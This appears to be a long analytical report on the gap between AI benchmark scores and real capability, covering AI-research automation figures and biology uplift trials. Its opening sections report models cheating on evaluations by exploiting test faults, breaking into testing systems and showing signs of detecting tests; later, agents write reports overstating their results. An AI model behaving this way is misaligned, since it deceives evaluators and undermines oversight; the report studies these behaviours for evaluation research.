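The tested model can inflate a score without its developer's involvement. In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was not yet on general release. It counts as cheating any case in which a model improves its result by exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden strategy. METR detected a higher rate of this than in any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. The model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

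| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, solves 30 properly, cheats on 30 and fails 40. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the cheating attempts are left out and 60% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, could therefore be shorter or longer than these tasks.

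None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheated might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had not existed, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for measuring a strong model. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

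The choice also affects rankings. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 71 hours or more, it would be ahead of both.

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it is weaker than one based on METR's own test, because OpenAI had an interest in the result and METR could not tell from the trend whether the new model had departed from it. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the right to review the text before publication.

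The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined the same behaviour in its hacking tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it checked, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview, tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models didn't clearly cheat more or less often, which led AISI to think the details of training matter more than ability alone. When asked afterwards, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

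An automated monitor counted these attempts and may have missed some. But an attempt inflates a score only if it succeeds and nobody notices. AISI's staff read the records of each published capability evaluation by hand, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has affected the results. This checking takes time, and AISI worries that evaluators may have to skip some of it if developers release models faster.

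On a hacking test, cheating can itself be evidence of danger. A model that breaks into the testing system instead of its assigned target has failed the task, but it has still broken into a computer system. Evaluators who record only the failure lose that information. Low scores can also mislead because some models show signs of detecting that they are being tested.

### Evidence that rankings survive

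A benchmark can remain useful despite heavy use. The best evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers competed on the same public test sets for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of two of these test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They took images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions and then tested models from the whole period on the new versions.

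Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. By one measure, the drop for the best ImageNet model was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the model that originally ranked first came third on the new test, and the one that originally ranked fourth came first. AlexNet, a network from 2012, ranked 64th on both tests.

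There are three possible reasons for such a fall. The new images might be harder by chance, they might be harder because of some difference in how people selected them, or researchers might have tuned their models to the old images. Chance can't explain it, since 10,000 images give a margin of error of about one point. Tuning should have hurt recent models most, because their designers had seen the most earlier results on the test. Instead, recent models lost slightly less. On ImageNet the relationship was approximately

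new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

so each point gained on the old test was worth 1.11 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues therefore blame the selection of images. They could recover almost exactly the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest of their new images.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. It compares entries' scores on two parts of the test data in 120 contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Contestants see their scores on one part throughout the contest, while the other stays hidden and decides the winner. If people had tuned their entries to the visible part, its scores would have kept rising while the hidden scores stalled. In most contests, the two rose together. Even among the top entries, visible scores typically exceeded hidden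 ones by less than one percentage point of accuracy, if at all. The exceptions were mostly contests with unusual data, such as a visible part with only 90 examples or recordings from only seven people.

Both studies are good evidence against Strathern's strong wording of Goodhart's law. Thousands of people targeted these measures, and the better models still scored higher. But the conditions were favourable. Kaggle's contestants couldn't see the answers, and everyone in image recognition used the same training and test images. Both groups also wanted high scores. Neither study shows whether rankings stay accurate when some developers want a low score and others don't.

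### Why language models are a harder case

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who worked on the Kaggle study, argues in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that benchmarks helped to drive progress because their rankings hold up on new data, even though their absolute scores don't. In one test, researchers built a dataset from noisy web images that was as unlike ImageNet as they could make it. They trained the main image models on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

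Hardt thinks that language models have weakened this stability. They learn from huge collections of web text, so some have trained on far more material resembling a given test than others. He compares them to students who have prepared for an exam to different degrees. A weaker model may rank higher only because it trained on more of this material.

His remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tried a version of this that needs no separate training data. After the practice, the models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, agreed much better than before. Equal practice could also suit tests of dangerous capabilities because an attacker who obtained a model's weights could train it for the task too.

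Another problem with benchmarks that combine many tasks, which Hardt traces to the theory of voting, is that adding weaker models can change which model ranks first. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by adding up their places on three tests, with the lowest total winning. Model A beats model B on the first two tests and B beats A on the third, so A leads with a total of 4 to B's 5. Then two weaker models join, coming last on the first two tests but placing between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that test and its total rises to 6, so B takes the lead even though neither model has changed. Averaging the raw scores avoids this effect, but it can let one test with widely spread scores dominate the result.

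People are also running out of ways to grade models whose knowledge exceeds their own. Hardt notes that AI judges favour their own answers, and that when the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) describes Hardt as believing that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

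### When the order is enough

A ranking is enough for many of the decisions benchmarks were built for. A researcher who wants to know which of two training methods works better doesn't need to know how well either would do on other images. A company choosing between two programming assistants can also mostly rely on the ranking, if neither developer has tuned its model to the test much more than the other.

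A capability threshold depends on a model's absolute score. If a regulator had required safeguards for any image model with more than 75% accuracy on ImageNet, at least 30 of the models that Recht and colleagues examined would have needed them based on the original test. None would have needed them based on the new test, where the best model scored 72.2%. The order of the models was practically the same on both tests, and the new test followed the same instructions as the original. A threshold defined as a score on one test therefore depends on how hard that test's questions are, even if nobody has cheated.

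Rankings can still contribute to a safety decision when somebody has studied one of the ranked models in more depth. If a careful experiment found that an older model gave novices no useful help with a pathogen, a new model that ranks clearly below it on several relevant tests is probably no more helpful, as long as it had equal preparation and didn't hold back. But a new leading model usually ranks above every model studied this way. Its rank shows that it is more capable than those models, but not whether it has crossed the threshold. Ruling that out requires directly measuring what the model can do.

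## Test scores compared with real work

Automated AI research is the easiest dangerous capability to observe directly, because AI developers use their own models for research every day and can record how often the models succeed. Models' performance on ordinary programming also provides evidence, since much of AI research consists of writing and running code.

### Programmers with and without AI

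METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, in large open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

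This result conflicts with the developers' beliefs more than with METR's benchmark. The tasks took about two hours on average, and one of the main models the developers used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes. METR's curve implies that such a model, working alone, would complete only about a third of two-hour tasks. Checking and repairing the failures can easily take more time than the successes save.

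The slowdown finding is now out of date. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), data from a follow-up study suggest that newer models speed developers up considerably. METR no longer trusts the method, however, because some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, when they expected AI to help a lot. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the rest, a true saving of 25%. If the developer holds back three of the five tasks that benefit, the study finds a saving of only 14%. Many developers also now run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task a less informative measure than it was.

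Two field studies from 2026 avoid this problem by measuring output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which is good evidence that the extra changes were not junk. But a count of pull requests is a weak measure under such an order, because a developer can raise it by splitting one change into two, both of which may be sound.

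MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found increases of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in software releases. Downloads did not rise to match. A bottleneck could explain the gap between coding activity and releases. Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work on a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast. If everything else, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing the product, takes as long as before, releases rise by 30%.

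A benchmark that scores only the code would not measure any of this. The code itself may also be worse than its score suggests, since METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject many AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies have started to publish figures on how AI performs in real research work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a human would probably need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months of data, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating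 its own work*, described these as tasks that took the agents four to eight hours, but OpenAI meant the time a human would need. Readers of METR's time horizons often miss the same distinction.

In November OpenAI published an update under the same title, with estimates of how often agents finished tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four human hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of work mattered at least as much as the length. The update and a report on it, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), give these rates:

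| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

A single time horizon cannot represent such uneven results. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, an essay from Epoch AI, points out that horizons can differ by many orders of magnitude between kinds of task. A model can find a fact in a text that would take a person days to read, yet fail at a task that takes a person minutes.

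The unevenness also makes the trend harder to interpret. If half of the delegated tasks are monitoring and half are code for running models, the rates above give an average of 52%. If researchers then delegate three times as much monitoring as coding, the average rises to about 66% even though the model hasn't improved. OpenAI warns that changes in what its staff delegate may have affected its figures. The average could also understate improvement, because people who see agents succeed at easy tasks tend to try them on harder ones.

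Researchers at OpenAI value the agents. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep them for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. After METR's trial, such opinions deserve some caution, although choosing what to give up takes more thought than guessing how much time was saved. By October, the median researcher was also using $2,400 worth of agent use a day at list prices. This figure measures an input to research, and it would rise just as fast if the agents wasted most of the money.

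The resulting models are a better measure. iXBT reports that the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's own estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, but some of the difference could come from more computing power or from differences between the two versions of the index. The same researchers reported that the main ideas behind OpenAI's newest models still came mostly from people. Researchers who work on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed some ideas together with the agent, and one credited it with important insights.

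### The "automated research intern"

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and in the September post it announced that it had succeeded. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

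The same company set this proxy milestone, measured performance against it and declared it passed. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much direction it may receive. A system could qualify by completing one three-day task in five with a researcher correcting it twice a day, or by completing nine in ten after a single instruction. The second system would be far closer to replacing a researcher.

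The success rates published two months later are closer to the first picture. Agents working alone still failed at about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is compatible with the announcement, because an intern works under direction and the rates include only unaided successes. But anyone who took "research intern" to mean a system that could do an intern's job unsupervised would overestimate how close OpenAI was to automating its research.

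### Google's figures

A month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although agents were automating parts of it. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) contrasts this finding with Google co-founder Sergey Brin's statement that the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

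AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, according to iXBT, but in September researchers fully delegated only 11.9% of pull requests to an agent, up from 7.5% in April, and people still had to revise the rest. Someone could cite the first figure to make research at DeepMind sound mostly automated, or the second to make it sound as if automation had barely begun, but neither measures the speed of research. DeepMind tracks that with an index of 92 tests, which has risen about 30% faster since April than before, though the difference is not statistically significant. The report's conclusion rests on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists, so it depends heavily on the kind of personal judgement that misled the developers in METR's trial.

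### Naam's comparison

Google DeepMind also published a chart of success by task length, similar to OpenAI's but for a single period. In November 2026, Naam used both companies' data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam found that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and about 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

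Naam compared these lengths with those predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models that METR has tested, a five-point increase on the index goes with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. The predicted lengths were 33 times the real figure for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, which implies predictions of nearly nine hours for OpenAI and just over six hours for Google.

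The two success rates that OpenAI published for each month allow a rough check, because METR's curve relating success to task length has only two unknowns, the 50% time horizon and the steepness β. Treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
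| Steepness β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last figure matches Naam's, but the match is partly luck, because this calculation does not adjust for bad requests. It also extends the curve far below two hours, where small errors have a large effect. If the October rate for the shorter tasks had been 48% instead of 46%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 26 minutes.

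Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon inside OpenAI has lengthened much more slowly than forecasts and extrapolated charts suggested. The table supports this for the 80% horizon, which hardly moved in seven months. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold over the same period, doubling about every five months, not far behind the 3.6 months that METR found on its own tasks in November.

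### How much of the gap is real

Part of Naam's gap comes from the benchmark figures. The horizons of six to nine hours are predicted rather than measured, and an error of five index points would halve or double them. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times the OpenAI figure, and it may understate the gap because OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October.

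A larger correction concerns the people whose working times set the length of METR's tasks, who were skilled programmers but usually new to the code. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points to a test in METR's original paper, in which METR's own engineers fixed problems in their own code 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders did. At that ratio, an insider would take between half an hour and just under two hours on a task that the benchmark counts as nine hours. The gap at OpenAI would shrink from 33-fold to about two- to sevenfold, and the gap at Google from 41-fold to about two- to eightfold.

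This correction applies only if the companies' estimates describe the time of someone who already knows the code. "Human work" at OpenAI naturally reads that way, but if the classifier's estimates were for an average programmer, they would be longer and closer to METR's. Naam puts the difference between insiders and outsiders at up to tenfold, which would leave a three- to fourfold gap. METR's method also has an effect in the opposite direction, because METR measured most task lengths from successful attempts only, so people who gave up on a hard task did not increase its measured length.

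Measuring at 80% success also widens the gap. Suppose 15% of researchers' requests are so vague or broken that nobody could complete them, and on the rest an agent follows METR's curve with a steepness of 1. To reach 80% overall, the agent has to complete 94% of the sound requests, so its measured 80% horizon is too short by a factor of 4, compared with only 1.4 for its 50% horizon. Errors in the estimated lengths have a similar effect, because some long tasks are counted as short and lower the success rate there. Either problem would flatten the curve, and OpenAI's curve for October is clearly flatter than METR's.

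Naam's adjustment should remove some of this, depending on how many requests were actually bad. But vague requests are a normal part of research, and a competent assistant would ask the researcher what they meant. Removing these requests makes the comparison fairer to the agent but less representative of the job.

Other errors make the agents look better than they are. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct. A classifier may count such work as a success. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate and probably keep many that they expect an agent to ruin, so agents might do worse on a random sample of research work.

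### Messy tasks and the trend

Benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program must be able to score them. METR's original paper rated its tasks for "messiness", such as a changing environment or mistakes that cannot be undone. No model then available succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its headline result. Witkin considers the benchmark beyond repair, partly because only a small group of people timed the tasks and METR found most of them through its staff's contacts. Witkin also objects to their hourly pay, which rewarded slow work despite bonuses for speed.

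Several readers replied that the length of the tasks hardly matters as long as the trend is sound. In *The most important graph in AI*, Todd gives the strongest argument for this view, which is that models improved at a similar rate on messier tasks, starting from a lower level. A constant gap like this delays a capability beyond the date the benchmark suggests but does not prevent it.

Witkin answers that the errors may not be constant. A five-minute task takes almost anyone about five minutes, but a ten-hour task might take an expert one hour. If so, METR overstates the length of long tasks more than short ones, and the true horizon has grown more slowly than the published one. Witkin may be partly right, since the OpenAI figures show a doubling time of five months at 50% and a nearly flat line at 80%. But those figures cover only seven months at one company, with a changing mix of tasks,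 which is too little data to be sure.

Goodhart's law suggests that the gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work will grow. Developers can most easily train models on tasks that a program can check, and these tasks also suit benchmarks. Models can therefore improve faster on these tasks than on other work, even if no developer trains on a benchmark's questions.

### Tests of whole research projects

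Research involves more than completing tasks that a researcher has already defined. In 2024, METR compared AI agents with 61 machine-learning experts for its *AI R&D Evaluation Report*. The experts made 71 attempts at seven research-engineering problems. With two hours per problem, every agent tested did better than the humans, but with eight hours, the humans overtook the best agent. The models are long out of date, but the result is a useful warning about short tests, because a two-hour limit would have made the agents look like the better researchers.

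In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave models a harder problem in October, asking them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method. The test no longer measures invention once the method is in the training data, so Epoch will need a new discovery for each generation of models.

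One method is a small sample, and most human researchers would also fail to match a particular breakthrough within a set budget. The overstated reports are more informative, because a lab that relied on agents to run its research would have to check their conclusions, which would take the time of the people it hoped to replace.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on complete research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents six days, thousands of dollars and computing power to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls this a "shadow evaluation" because the agent follows the same path as a study people have already done. The agent can't find the answer online, and the papers' own authors, who have spent months on the question, review its work.

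The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both of the resulting papers without hesitation. The reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents soon abandoned them based on poor or synthetic data. Within a day the agents had dropped their most ambitious aims, and neither changed direction after that. When their own AI reviews found problems that the human experts also raised later, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent and hours left before the deadline.

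These failures are hard to see in a benchmark of defined tasks, because somebody has already chosen a question worth answering and made sure that it has an answer. They are consistent with reports from OpenAI's staff that the agents were poor at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. However, the study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the faults, such as stopping early, look easier to train away than poor scientific judgement.

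### The size and direction of the gap

For well-defined research tasks, the evidence suggests that the task lengths implied by benchmarks are roughly two to ten times those that agents manage at work. Naam's figure of 33 to 41 times is for 80% success and does not adjust for how fast insiders work. At 50% success, the unadjusted gap is about twelvefold, since METR's best public model reached 27 hours in November and OpenAI's October figures imply 2.2 hours. If insiders work five times as fast as the people METR timed, the gap falls to a little over twofold, and if they work 18 times as fast, it disappears. No ratio is meaningful yet for open-ended research, because the agents' papers failed altogether.

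Benchmarks therefore mostly overstate how close models are to doing AI research alone, but models can be dangerous without doing it alone. An agent that fails at half of its tasks can still speed up a team if its failures are easy to spot and waste little time or money, and OpenAI's median researcher now runs agents for the equivalent of several working days each day. METR estimated, as Naam acknowledges, that Anthropic's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably in large part because of AI-assisted research. A developer that waited for agents to complete week-long projects unaided before tightening its safeguards could miss most of that acceleration.

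The gap between test scores and real work is probably smaller where a computer can check the result. Some parts of AI research are like this, such as making a program run faster without changing its output, and they may be much further along than the average success rate at OpenAI suggests.

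## Test scores compared with help to attackers

AI models now do well on hacking and biology tests that experts find difficult. The evidence on how much this would help an attacker is much better for hacking, because attack software is far quicker to check than instructions for making a virus.

### What the biology tests ask

LAB-Bench is a set of multiple-choice questions about the work of a research assistant, such as interpreting figures, working with DNA sequences and spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, some in biology. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the nonprofit SecureBio, is more closely related to a real danger. Its 322 questions describe problems with virology experiments, often with images, and ask how to solve them. SecureBio tried to choose questions whose answers could not be found online.

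In early 2023, AI models scored below human experts on most published biology tests. By June 2025 they were clearly ahead, according to Ho and Berg's analysis for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025). Of the three tests that developers reported most often, only VCT still left much room for higher scores. Expert virologists with internet access average about 22% on VCT questions in their own specialities. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61%.

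These tests leave out most of what an attacker would have to do. They don't show whether the person reading the model's advice can handle living cells, obtain materials and equipment, or keep going through months of failure. Experts also write the questions in the right technical terms, whereas a novice may not know which details to mention. Ho and Berg are especially doubtful about the protocol questions in LAB-Bench, because the designers planted mistakes in published protocols and an attacker could read the correct originals.

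These omissions make a high score look more alarming than it is. Another omission makes scores understate the danger, because most tests allow only one answer per question, while an attacker could consult several models for weeks. Ho and Berg conclude that a low score would be good evidence of little danger, but a high score is ambiguous. Scores are now high, so the tests can no longer provide much reassurance and can't confirm the danger.

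### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence about uplift in biology comes from a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks, they worked in a fully equipped laboratory on harmless tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no instructions.

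The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The first group used the best models available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

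Four people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without them, or raised it to more than two and a half times that rate.

The result is more informative in absolute terms, where the same counts give an interval from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. Murray and colleagues used a rise of 10 percentage points among science and engineering undergraduates as an example of a biology threshold. The trial is evidence against an uplift that large from the models of mid-2025, but it tested easier work than making a dangerous virus and could not have ruled out a rise of 5 points.

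The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Forecasters also overestimated the success rates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey, taken before the results came out, of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The survey's forecasts were 12% without AI models and 27% with them.

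Smaller achievements suggest that the models helped a little. On growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, partly because few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

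An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also compared people using an AI model with people who had only the internet. Its roughly ten participants were staff with no laboratory experience. The results showed signs of a benefit, but the group was too small to establish one.

### Bad advice or lack of practice

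A model that scores higher than virologists might fail to help a novice because laboratory work depends on practice that no text can replace. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some techniques are easier to show than to describe. But the models may also have given bad advice, and later models could give better advice.

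Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the second explanation by reading participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks from a DNA assembly task. The original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as having requested the right materials, but the notebooks showed that many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. Manual work had looked like the main obstacle because only 12 of the 56 completed the task.

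The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21%. Choosing the materials required only computation, so the models should have been most useful for that step. If better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions.

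In a SecureBio article from October 2026, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. Still, about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though they had a laboratory, materials and two months of paid time. The low completion rate is good evidence that the work was hard for novices in 2025, but weak evidence of how much a model from late 2026 would help them.

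### Novices at a computer

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect with models from the same period. It gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background took the written tests, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and most did one long computing task under one of the two conditions.

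According to the study's summary, AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But this figure is a ratio of odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At an accuracy of 5%, the odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.22, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%. Zhang and colleagues report adjusted accuracies of about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, so accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large effect.

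On VCT, novices with AI models beat the experts but scored far below the models of 2026 working alone:

| Who took the test | Average VCT score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5% |
| Experts with the internet | 22% |
| Novices with AI models from 2025 | 28% |
| Latest AI models alone | 55–61% |

The comparison with experts isn't entirely fair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models from 2025 often outscored the novices who were using them. Some novices probably rejected correct advice because they had no good way to judge it. In one long virology task, AI gave no benefit (53% with it, 58% without). Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given every participant the key scientific paper. If they are right, much of AI's benefit on such tasks comes from helping people find information, and it shrinks once they have the right source.

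The study's main weakness is that it measures how much AI helps people score well on a test, which a participant can do by pasting in the question and copying the answer. About 80% of the participants with AI got direct answers to key questions. Someone working in a laboratory can't copy answers this way, because no one has written out the questions for them. This difference could explain most of the gap between the two studies, since the models were largely the same and both studies compared novices with and without them.

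Of the participants with AI models, 89.6% showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The Active Site trial did not test these safeguards because it used models with their filters removed.

### Developers' own trials

AI companies run smaller trials on newer models. In the safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes one in which biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus. The biologists only had to write it, not carry it out. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, each of which would have made the whole procedure fail:

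| Group | Participants | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The Mythos group did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet. But its best protocol had two critical failures, and its average was far above the 1.8 critical failures that Anthropic had set as a notable result. The table also shows how noisy such small trials are. The Opus 4.6 group did worse than the group with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because it had three days to finish instead of four, or by chance.

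Anthropic also asked ten biologists to plan a biological catastrophe with the model's help. Expert graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model and was likely to succeed. In a separate exercise, more than a dozen specialists questioned the model. The median specialist thought it saved meaningful time, and several noticed that it overcomplicated its designs and rarely challenged a bad idea.

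The participants in these trials were far from novices, and none of them did laboratory work. The trials therefore show how much the model helps trained people plan, which is not the question Active Site studied. Trained people may be more worrying than novices, because they can recognise some of the model's mistakes and already have laboratory skills. No trial has yet measured how much AI helps experts with laboratory work.

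### Epoch AI's critique

Ho and Berg examined what eight AI companies had published about their biology tests by mid-2025. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For four of the companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek), they found no published information. When a company reported a more realistic test, it usually gave too little detail for outsiders to interpret the result.

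Ho and Berg's example is a planning trial for Claude Opus 4. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant extra risk was five times that, or 125%. The company didn't say whether scores could exceed 100%. Companies have a good reason to keep some details secret, because a scoring guide for a weapons plan could help an attacker, but that reason doesn't apply to the range of the scale. Ho and Berg also note that a company has an incentive to test too lightly, and say they would trust outside evaluators more.

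They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But because nobody could rule it out, they considered Anthropic's precautions for Claude Opus 4 largely justified. Some of their critique is now out of date, because the laboratory trial they wanted has taken place and the Mythos report gives group sizes and failure counts.

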